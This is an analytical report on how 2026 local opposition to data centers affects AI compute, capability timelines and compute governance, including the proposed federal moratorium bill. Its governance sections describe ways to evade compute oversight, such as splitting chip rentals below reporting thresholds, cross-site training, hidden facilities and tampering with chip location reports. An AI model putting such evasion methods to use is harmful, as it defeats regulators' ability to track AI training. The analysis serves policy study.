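Most buildings due in 2027 already have their permits, so any reduction in compute from the local restrictions of 2026 will come mostly in 2028 or later. Chip supply should be improving by then, so powered buildings could become the scarcest input just as the projects that local governments refused in 2026 would have opened.

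Texas has the most capacity at risk, with almost 30 percent of the American total forecast for 2028, or about 19 GW. Barkin and colleagues estimate that the state's permit freeze will have run for about eight months if it lasts until the legislature's session ends on May 31, 2027. It will have run for nearly a year if developers must wait for new rules to take effect in late summer. Those dates are five to nine months later than a restart in December 2026. If every Texas project due in 2028 opened that much later, the loss would be 8 to 14 GW-years. The actual loss should be well below that, because some projects already have their permits and others can absorb a delay.

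Before the November elections, Barkin and colleagues calculated how much capacity due in 2028 was in states where the next governor might pause construction. The total was about 30 GW if the candidate who favored a pause won in every such state, and 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidate did. Gina Hinojosa's victory in Texas alone would raise the lower figure to about 24 GW. *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms* (Mawson, 2026) cites a similar estimate from the bank UBS that pauses could put about 30 percent of the American additions expected in 2028 at risk. That would be about 19 GW of the 62.2 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts.

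In October, moratoria were delaying only 11 percent of the capacity in the areas they covered. The same share of the 24 GW at risk would be 2.7 GW. The share will probably be higher in 2028, because most of the projects at risk haven't started construction and the pauses would cover whole states.

The United States could lose 24 GW of the additions forecast for 2028 and still add as much as in 2027. Losing that much to local opposition would stop yearly additions from growing, but total compute would keep rising.

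Opposition can also reduce capacity by blocking transmission lines and gas pipelines rather than the data centers themselves. Refusing one line or pipeline can hold up every campus that planned to use it. These projects usually cross many properties and sometimes several counties, which gives opponents more opportunities to object.

Communities that allow a project may still make it more expensive through conditions and tariffs. Barkin and colleagues worry less about these conditions than about refusals, since a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling and then build. Some developers already offer credits toward household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have begun to give up NDAs.

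Only an extreme rise in electricity prices would matter. A campus with 1 GW of IT power and 20 percent overhead, running at an average of 70 percent of capacity, uses about 7.4 million megawatt-hours a year. A tariff that added $20 per megawatt-hour would cost it about $150 million a year, far less than the roughly $5.2 billion in value that its servers and networks lose each year.

Delay becomes expensive once a developer has borrowed and spent money. A gigawatt of data center capacity needs $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. If the developer has borrowed the full amount, each month of delay costs $150 million in interest at 15 percent, or $60 million at 6 percent. A hyperscaler can survive a year of these interest payments, but a smaller company might lose the project.

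Banks were already becoming more selective about projects before the election, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. They may have been responding to the risk of local opposition, but higher interest rates and doubts about AI revenue would also make them more selective.

A request to connect to the grid adds to the supply of spare sites only if its developer can get land, power and a permit in the same place. The loss of some early projects may therefore matter, even though SemiAnalysis counts more than a terawatt (1,000 GW) of requests from large users to connect to American grids.

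Suppose 100 GW of early proposals normally lead to 20 GW of finished data centers. If councils refuse 30 GW of the proposals at random, finished capacity falls to 14 GW. If they refuse only proposals that would have failed anyway, it stays at 20 GW. The actual figure is probably in between, since residents organize against well-financed campuses as well as weak ones.

Doubts about future sites could also reduce the supply of chips. A memory manufacturer deciding in 2027 whether to build another plant must guess how many data centers will need its products after 2030. If it expects a shortage of sites, it may build less, and chips could then stay scarce even after councils become more willing to approve data centers. This is speculative, but investors reacted to the November elections as if losing sites would reduce chip sales.

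On November 5, two days after the vote, Nvidia fell 8 percent and the memory maker Micron about 14 percent in midday trading, Oreskovic reports. Investors who were sure that memory would remain the scarcest input should have expected a threat to data center sites to have little effect on Micron's sales. In response to the results, Ives predicted that growth in capital spending would peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He also expected developers to drop at least 10 percent of 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centers, and up to 20 percent to face longer reviews.

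The market's reaction is hard to interpret, though. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, reports that Nvidia fell only 3 percent on the day after the election and that some of the largest technology companies rose. Disappointing earnings contributed to the falls at some chip companies on November 5. Semiconductor stocks worldwide were already about 20 percent below their peak before the election, and Mawson reports that analysts blamed borrowing costs and uncertain returns as well as politics.

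Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said on November 4 that building in the United States is "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler is considering sites abroad.

### What would reveal a shortage of sites

A shortage of sites may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary slowdown. Gradient Flow suggests that a pullback in spending might appear as campuses opening late, slower chip orders and more talk of "rephasing" on earnings calls. Companies would report much the same if their customers were losing interest in AI.

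Prices and inventories can help tell the causes apart.

| Scarcest input | Rents for installed chips | Uninstalled chips in storage | Powered buildings without chips | Rents for powered buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High or rising | Few | Many | Flat or falling |
| Powered buildings | High or rising | Many | Few | Rising |
| Finance or customer demand | Falling, if demand is weak | Few, once companies cut orders | Some | Flat or falling |

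SpaceXAI's rent cuts fit the bottom row best, and March's rising rents fit either of the other two rows. The chips without power that Nadella described are what one would expect if buildings were the scarcest input, at least at Microsoft.

Even a confirmed shortage of buildings might have nothing to do with local opposition. To measure the effect of opposition, a researcher could track how many of the projects that had land and power by a certain date failed to get permits. A researcher could also compare the interest rates on loans to two similar projects that have the same tenant, where only one has its permits. The difference is roughly what lenders charge for the risk that permits will be refused.

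Construction starts would give the earliest warning of a site shortage. Given usual build times, most of the capacity due in late 2028 must be under construction by mid-2027. SemiAnalysis counts how many megawatts the hyperscalers start building each quarter, and that number was at a record in October. If starts fall in the first half of 2027 while chip deliveries and rents for powered buildings rise, sites will probably have become the scarcest input.

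## What less compute would do to AI timelines

If local opposition reduces total compute, developers will reach any given level of compute later than planned. The faster compute is growing, the shorter the delay from a given loss. AI capabilities may be delayed less than compute, since developers also improve AI by finding better algorithms, and AI systems now do part of that research.

### From lost compute to lost time

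Suppose compute grows by a factor g each year, and a fraction f of it disappears for good. To get back to the planned level, the remainder must grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f), which takes

delay in years = −ln(1 − f) ÷ ln(g)

In 2025 Epoch AI put g at about 2.2 because OpenAI's spending on compute had risen from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer Epoch AI estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The older figure covers only one company, and it measures spending, which grows more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more computation every year.

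| Share of compute lost | Delay at g = 2.2 | Delay at g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 months | 0.5 months |
| 10% | 1.6 months | 1.1 months |
| 30% | 5.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 10.5 months | 7.0 months |

The table uses shares of all compute, while most figures on local opposition are shares of one year's new capacity. The moratoria in force in October 2026, for example, were delaying 6 percent of the American capacity due in 2027. If compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, that year's additions make up 70 percent of the year-end total. Losing 6 percent of the additions would therefore reduce American compute by about 4 percent, a delay of 13 days. If compute grows 2.2-fold instead, the delay is 15 days. Both estimates are probably too high, because they assume that nobody replaces the lost sites and that powered buildings are the scarcest input.

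State pauses put much more capacity at risk in 2028. Losing all of it, about 24 GW, would set American compute back by three to four months.

A single developer could fall further behind than the national average. If a company planned to get 30 percent of its compute from one campus and that campus was refused, it would be 3.6 months behind its own schedule at the faster growth rate until it found a replacement.

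A lasting fall in the growth rate matters more than a one-time loss of compute, because the delay it causes keeps getting longer. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years to grow tenfold. If g falls from 2.2 to 1.8, a tenfold increase takes 3.9 years instead of 2.9. The same proportional cut to the newer figure, from 3.3 to 2.7, delays a tenfold increase by almost five months and a hundredfold increase by twice that.

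Opposition could cause a lasting fall in compute growth by making every expansion take longer. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would expand compute in steps, waiting to see the returns from each before paying for the next. At 2.2-fold growth, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to postpone it to about 2035. If permit disputes added another six months to every tenfold increase, growth would fall from 3.3-fold to 2.6-fold a year. A single six-month pause would not have this effect, since growth could return to its old rate afterward.

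### From compute to the tasks AI can do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) connects compute to a measure of AI capability called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, introduced the measure and found that the horizon for software tasks at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

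The model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is the compute that trains the model, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The function F converts their product, called effective compute, into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ determines how much running more experiments helps. A positive β means that each improvement is harder to find than the last. The equation has no term for the number of researchers, so Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute alone limits research.

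The link between compute and the time horizon follows in a few steps. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That ratio settles at a constant value only when A grows λ/β times as fast as E, in logarithmic terms. From the first equation, the time horizon grows at s times the combined growth of C and A, where s is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1 percent more training compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and

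growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that s was constant. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. The equation also implies that a delay in compute eventually causes an equal delay in the time horizon, so the delays in the table above would also apply to capabilities.

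Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether s is constant. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If s is constant, a chart of time horizon against compute with both axes logarithmic should show a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

The results mostly fit. After each combination of model family and benchmark got its own starting level, one shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation in 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the larger models with too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent.

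Two families are a small sample, though, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They measured Llama's time horizons directly, but less carefully than METR normally does.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. On that path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. An AI agent that completes one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

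All of this delay comes from a slowdown in OpenAI's budget, which would happen even without local opposition. The forecast shows how sensitive timelines could be to a lasting fall in compute growth, whatever the cause, but the moratoria of 2026 have so far caused nothing close to a slowdown of that size.

The delays could also be longer than in the main forecast. When Whitfill and colleagues let s decline as compute grows, as the flattening suggests it might, the forecast delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability rose from two years to seven.

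Recent progress suggests earlier dates. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, two trends fit capabilities better than one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models. If the time horizon is also growing faster than it did before 2025, the dates of 2029 and 2033 are too late. The gap between them should also be smaller, because a slowdown in compute growth in 2028 wouldn't delay milestones that developers reach before then.

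### Whether compute or labor limits research

The assumption that only compute limits research has looked weaker since November 2026, when METR reported on Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the 11-week investigation. METR reviewed internal performance, compute and staffing data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

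If compute for experiments had been the only limit, faster researchers would have had no compute to test their extra ideas. The finding therefore suggests that labor was also scarce and that AI has relieved part of the shortage.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and an estimate of 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but this finding is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

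METR's result is consistent with compute still mattering. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working for the overall pace of AI progress to double. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments hasn't grown any faster than before, labor must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her guess to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as research accelerates. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

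A tenfold increase in effective labor that only doubles progress is what one would expect if compute were a serious constraint.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives compute a larger role. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50 percent. METR had ruled out training compute as the explanation, but his objection is about research compute. He reasons partly from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR's team saw internal data that he did not.

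His calculation uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, losing 10 percent of research compute slows software progress by less than 5 percent, and losing 30 percent slows it by 15 percent. A company could make up for the 30 percent loss with 34 percent more labor.

But AI labor needs compute too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). A developer short of chips would have to choose between running experiments and running the AI agents that design them, so it couldn't simply substitute AI labor for experiments.

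In an appendix that accounts for labor, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that halving the growth rate of compute would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent, instead of the 50 percent estimated without labor. They used the growth of OpenAI's staff, which was 1.6-fold a year. AI could make the reduction much smaller by adding to effective labor. Using their values and compute growth of 3.3-fold a year, the reduction would be 42 percent with the same staff growth, but 26 percent if effective labor grew tenfold a year.

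Direct estimates of how easily labor can replace compute disagree. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when neither input can replace the other and rises as replacement gets easier. Measuring research compute as a single total gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labor could easily replace compute. Counting how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run gave −0.10, which is effectively zero. A company could have plenty of compute for small tests but too little to test whether an idea works at full scale.

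Newer theoretical work hasn't resolved this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human researchers but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. Their condition is roughly

return to research × r × 6.5 > 1

where r is the increase in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. The number 6.5 is how many points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The acceleration would then sustain itself if r exceeded about 15 percent. Their rough estimate, from September 2026, was 9 percent and rising.

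Below that threshold, progress slows unless compute or staff keeps growing, so a lasting shortage of data centers would still matter. Above it, progress could speed up even with a fixed number of chips.

A one-time loss of compute causes about twice as long a delay under one assumption as under the other. Suppose a developer loses 10 percent of its compute, which normally grows 3.3-fold a year. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, as in the main model by Whitfill and colleagues, capabilities arrive 32 days late. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless, effective compute grows almost tenfold a year, and the delay is 17 days. METR's finding makes a delay closer to 17 days more likely than it seemed in 2025.

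### Protecting the next model

A developer that loses compute can choose which work to cut. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

If a company with that split loses 30 percent of its research compute, it can keep the final training run at full size by cutting everything else by a third. The next model arrives on time, but later models get fewer improvements because the company runs fewer experiments. In Tadepalli's model, a one-third cut in research compute slows software progress by about 17 percent. The effect of losing a campus might therefore not show until a year or more after it should have opened.

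The largest training runs are also easy to protect because they use a small share of a large AI company's computing capacity. The largest run with a public estimate drew a little over 100 MW in August 2026, so a company with several gigawatts could lose a whole campus and still have room for a larger run.

Developers can't keep raising training's share of their compute indefinitely. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that doing so could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if total compute grew more slowly. With total compute growing 2.2-fold a year, training's share would have to multiply by 2.3 each year. Starting at 10 percent, it would pass half of the total after two years. A developer with no room left to raise that share by 2028 would be less able to offset the loss of sites that year.

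Developers can also free up chips by raising prices or limiting customers' use. But customers' payments help pay for the next data center, so this could turn a temporary shortage into slower growth later. An AI company with a large free service has more to cut than one whose customers nearly all pay.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much room a company has to reallocate compute. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of their research budgets developers spend running AI models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they allocate compute and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

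Scarcity could also encourage efficiency. When chips are plentiful, a developer may prefer to train a larger model than to spend months making the code faster. A shortage makes faster code more attractive. Past progress suggests the potential gains are large. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

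Algorithmic efficiency usually triples each year, which is fast enough to make up for a 10 percent loss of compute in 35 days. But most of that improvement would have happened anyway, so only the extra progress that scarcity causes reduces the delay.

That extra progress may be small, because developers already have strong reasons to save compute. Some methods also have limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that pretraining algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, developers need large experiments to find or benefit from the best improvements, and a compute shortage makes large experiments the hardest to run.

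### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

Parekh reports that Anthropic announced at the end of November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of the delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In the group's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

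A six-week delay therefore sets progress back by about 5 to 7 percent of that time, because Anthropic's other research continues. Its researchers can keep testing ideas with the same chips and AI agents, and the delayed model can include whatever they find during the delay.

The group expects a larger effect from another measure, a waiting period before a developer may use each new model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

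| Delay | Milestone | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, once, before pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14 days for each new model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days for each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days for each new model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days for each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

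*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the same group's model to a later milestone, superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Both delays are more than twice the length of a single wait because the wait applies to every new AI model. The total is still only a few months because researchers meanwhile use the best AI model already available, which is only slightly worse.

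All these figures come from one model of how AI research will speed up. They depend on its assumptions about how much research AI can do and how much compute that takes.

When Anthropic postpones pretraining, its chips can still run experiments or serve customers, but the owner of a data center that opens nine months late can't use its chips for anything during that time unless they can go into another building. Permit disputes also tend to last much longer than six weeks.

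On the other hand, a refusal usually affects only part of a developer's compute. Suppose a fixed share of all new capacity keeps opening late, by the same amount each time. Total compute then falls behind schedule by at most

share of new capacity delayed × length of delay

If 6 percent of new capacity always opened nine months late, total compute would be at most 16 days behind. A company with a third of its new capacity on sites that open a year late would be at most four months behind. Once sites stop opening late, the company catches up on compute, but it will have trained some weaker models in the meantime. Those models would also have been less useful for research, so the company's capabilities could still be behind after its compute has caught up.

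Most of the loss would come in 2028 or later, and that timing may matter as much as the amount lost. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that forecast is right, losing a campus in 2028 would be too late to delay the automation of AI research, but it would limit how many automated researchers a company could run afterward. If automation takes until the 2030s, companies could lose sites for several years before it happens.

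## What opposition does to the regulation of AI through compute

Local refusals affect where data centers are built, how large they are, and how much compute exists. Location and size matter for compute governance, which means regulating AI by tracking, allocating or limiting the chips and data centers it needs. A government can more easily check how companies train their models if the chips are in a few large buildings on its own territory.

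### Why compute is easier to regulate than software

The standard argument for regulating AI through compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Anyone with access to an algorithm or a trained model can copy it and send it abroad because it is information, whereas chips are physical objects that need buildings, electricity and cooling. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI on four properties.

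| Property | Meaning | Compute | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Outsiders can find it | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | A supplier or government can deny access to it | High | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | Outsiders can measure and verify the amount | High | Medium | Medium |
| Supply chain concentration | Few companies produce it | High | Low | Medium |

The supply chain for advanced chips is especially concentrated. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs, TSMC made most of the advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML made the lithography machines that TSMC needed.

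These properties could let a government see who can train the most capable models, steer compute toward safer projects, and cut off a developer that breaks the rules. An October 2023 executive order required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some proposals go much further, such as a public reserve that would buy AI chips and release them in stages, or chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their license. Sastry and colleagues call enforcement built into the chips "highly speculative."

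Compute is a better tool for regulating training than for regulating use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. He proposes that governments prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory.

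He thinks this is still feasible because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, but several trends are making it harder. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, depending on the estimate, so a legal limit on training compute would have to keep falling. Chips are spreading to smaller countries, and developers are learning to train one model across separate clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means. It also cites the scholar Milton Mueller, who objects that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over computing in general.

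Local refusals limit compute without controlling who uses it. Sastry and colleagues see the same weakness in a simple cap on chip production, which would raise prices but wouldn't let the government choose who gets the chips. A council that rejects a data center campus often doesn't know who the tenant would be, and a careful AI developer can lose a site as easily as a reckless one.

### When sites move abroad

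Congress could authorize federal inspectors to enter a data center in Wisconsin, demand its records and seek a court order to shut it down. In Abu Dhabi, U.S. inspectors would need the host government's consent. Moving a campus abroad therefore weakens a power that the United States could give itself but has barely used, while moving it from Ohio to Texas makes no difference to federal inspection.

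Foreign sites could also complicate an international agreement. Barnett expects such an agreement to start with the United States and China, each bringing in its allies. If AI development spreads to more countries, more governments have to agree and open their sites to inspectors.

The United States keeps some control over compute abroad because it can attach security and reporting conditions to chip export licenses, as it did for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that export controls remain relevant even if developers spread training over many sites. American AI companies also remain subject to American law, so Congress could require safety tests for a model they train in the Gulf.

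But this control is strongest before the chips leave the country, because the government can't easily take them back afterward, though it can still withhold later shipments. Barnett wants new chips to report their location securely and to stop working if they can't. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), someone could falsify those reports by tampering with a chip, and current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent this.

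All of this would matter more if local opposition were driving much compute abroad, but none of the documented Gulf projects began because an American town rejected a data center.

### Whether smaller sites are harder to find

A developer that can't get permission for a large campus may divide it among smaller sites. Many restrictions apply only above a threshold such as 20 or 25 MW. By Epoch AI's formula, a 20 MW facility can hold about 8,200 to 9,600 chips rated at 1,000 watts, close to the low end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Matching a campus with 1 GW of IT power would take 60 to 70 such sites. Few developers would want to negotiate that many land deals and grid connections, so five sites of 200 MW are more plausible. Those would still be hard to hide.

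A company could also rent chips from several cloud providers and keep its use of each below the level that triggers a report. This is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid scrutiny. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training across sites needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them. Local opposition gives developers one more reason to use these methods, but they would probably do so anyway, because the largest training runs may eventually need more power than one site can supply.

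Off-grid campuses leave fewer records with utilities, but their air-permit applications can describe the power plant in detail, as Project Jupiter's did. Satellites can detect the construction of data centers and power plants. Infrared images can help show whether a data center is running, because a running one may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. The UAE's idea of putting its most sensitive facilities inside mountains would make them harder to see, although intelligence agencies have ways to detect underground construction.

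Local opposition can make data centers easier to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists social media posts and news reports among the ways to discover undeclared sites, along with inspections and suppliers' records. Residents' campaigns against a project generate many such posts and reports. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that environmental groups in Memphis flew over xAI's Colossus data center with a thermal camera to count the turbines running without permits. The groups were concerned about pollution, but a turbine count also gives a rough idea of how many chips a site can run.

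Developers may respond to opposition with more secrecy. When a newspaper asked how much water Google's data centers were using in The Dalles, Oregon, the city sued to keep the figures private because it had signed an NDA with Google. In Tucson, officials under an NDA negotiated for more than a year before residents learned of a planned data center. If opposition makes developers more careful to hide their plans, regulators may also learn about sites later. But Amazon and Google have started to give up NDAs, so opposition can also make developers more open.

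Zoning hearings don't show who is training which AI models. Even a complete list of data center sites and owners wouldn't show this, because most AI developers rent their chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore propose that cloud providers identify large customers and report heavy use to the government.

### What a town can bargain for

Towns and counties that can refuse a data center can ask for something in return for approval, and have obtained money, quieter equipment and changes to cooling systems. Some of the disclosures that residents ask for, particularly the tenant's name and the site's power capacity, would also help regulators.

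No locality seems to have obtained a condition on AI safety, such as outside testing of the models trained at a data center. Towns have zoning powers to manage how a use of land affects its surroundings. If they demand money or property in return for a permit, the Supreme Court's decisions in *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994) require the demand to be related to the project's impact and roughly proportionate to it. Payments for road repairs can meet that standard, but a payment for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be much harder to justify.

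A town that regulated AI training inside a data center could also end up in the national fight over AI regulation. Trump's plan to override state AI laws exempts most rules on data center infrastructure, but it might not exempt a town's conditions on models.

A developer could voluntarily agree to a safety condition in a contract with the town. But many developers are landlords with no control over what their tenants train, and few counties employ anyone who could evaluate a frontier model. The AI company could also train the model elsewhere and use the local site only to serve customers.

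States have broader powers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies, wherever their chips are. Politicians who want to stop construction statewide usually have aims other than regulating AI. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia supports a moratorium in the state that would exempt projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, cause pollution or involve NDAs and overly generous deals, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). These conditions don't restrict which models a developer can train.

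### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The main proposal connecting data center construction to AI safety is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. They announced it in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her House office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

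The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale," and any site over 20 MW with liquid cooling or at least 20 kW of power for a single server rack. The bill would also stop work on partly built campuses, which most local moratoria allow to continue. These campuses include most of the capacity due in 2027.

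The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it.

| Subject | What the new laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| AI safety | The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release |
| Jobs and wealth | Policies prevent job losses from AI, and AI companies share their wealth with the public |
| Bills and environment | New data centers don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment |
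| Local control | Affected communities can approve or reject each data center |
| Subsidies and labor | Data centers get no government subsidies and create union jobs |

Some of these conditions may be impossible to meet if read literally, since nobody knows how to prevent all job losses from AI. But a later Congress with enough votes could lift the freeze without meeting them. If Congress did meet the conditions, local vetoes would become a permanent part of federal policy.

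The safety condition applies to releasing a product, not to training a model. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment aren't enough to prevent the most severe harms, partly because thieves could steal a dangerous model or its developer could use it internally without releasing it.

The bill would also give the Energy Department power to inspect data centers, issue subpoenas and publish quarterly reports on each one. The reports would have to cover water, energy, noise, wages and financing, but would not have to list the number of chips or the companies using them. With those two additions, the reports would start to resemble the chip registry that advocates of compute governance want.

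To keep companies from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. No country has laws that meet the whole list, so the ban would initially apply almost everywhere. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, presents the ban as a way to stop a global race. The ban's effect on chips made in Taiwan would depend on how far American export law applied to them.

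The bill's prospects have improved, but it is still unlikely to become law soon. In March, the Associated Press considered it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). In July, it still had few supporters (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November, and the members of Congress who had most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has also called for a moratorium. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers.

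### How much time a freeze would buy

Sanders's office says the bill would slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up." Some people who work on AI safety also support a freeze, because they think researchers don't yet know how to control AI that is much more capable than people, and that any delay gives researchers more time to learn how.

Under the assumptions used for smaller losses of compute, a one-year national freeze might delay AI capabilities by six months to a year. The effect on the largest models could take longer to appear, because existing data centers would keep running. A company with 2 GW of chips could put half of them into one training run, which would use about ten times the power of the largest run with a public estimate. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach that size in about 17 months. However, the company would have to take chips away from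 customers and experiments. Supporters can also reply that the bill covers upgrades, which would prevent companies from filling old buildings with new chips.

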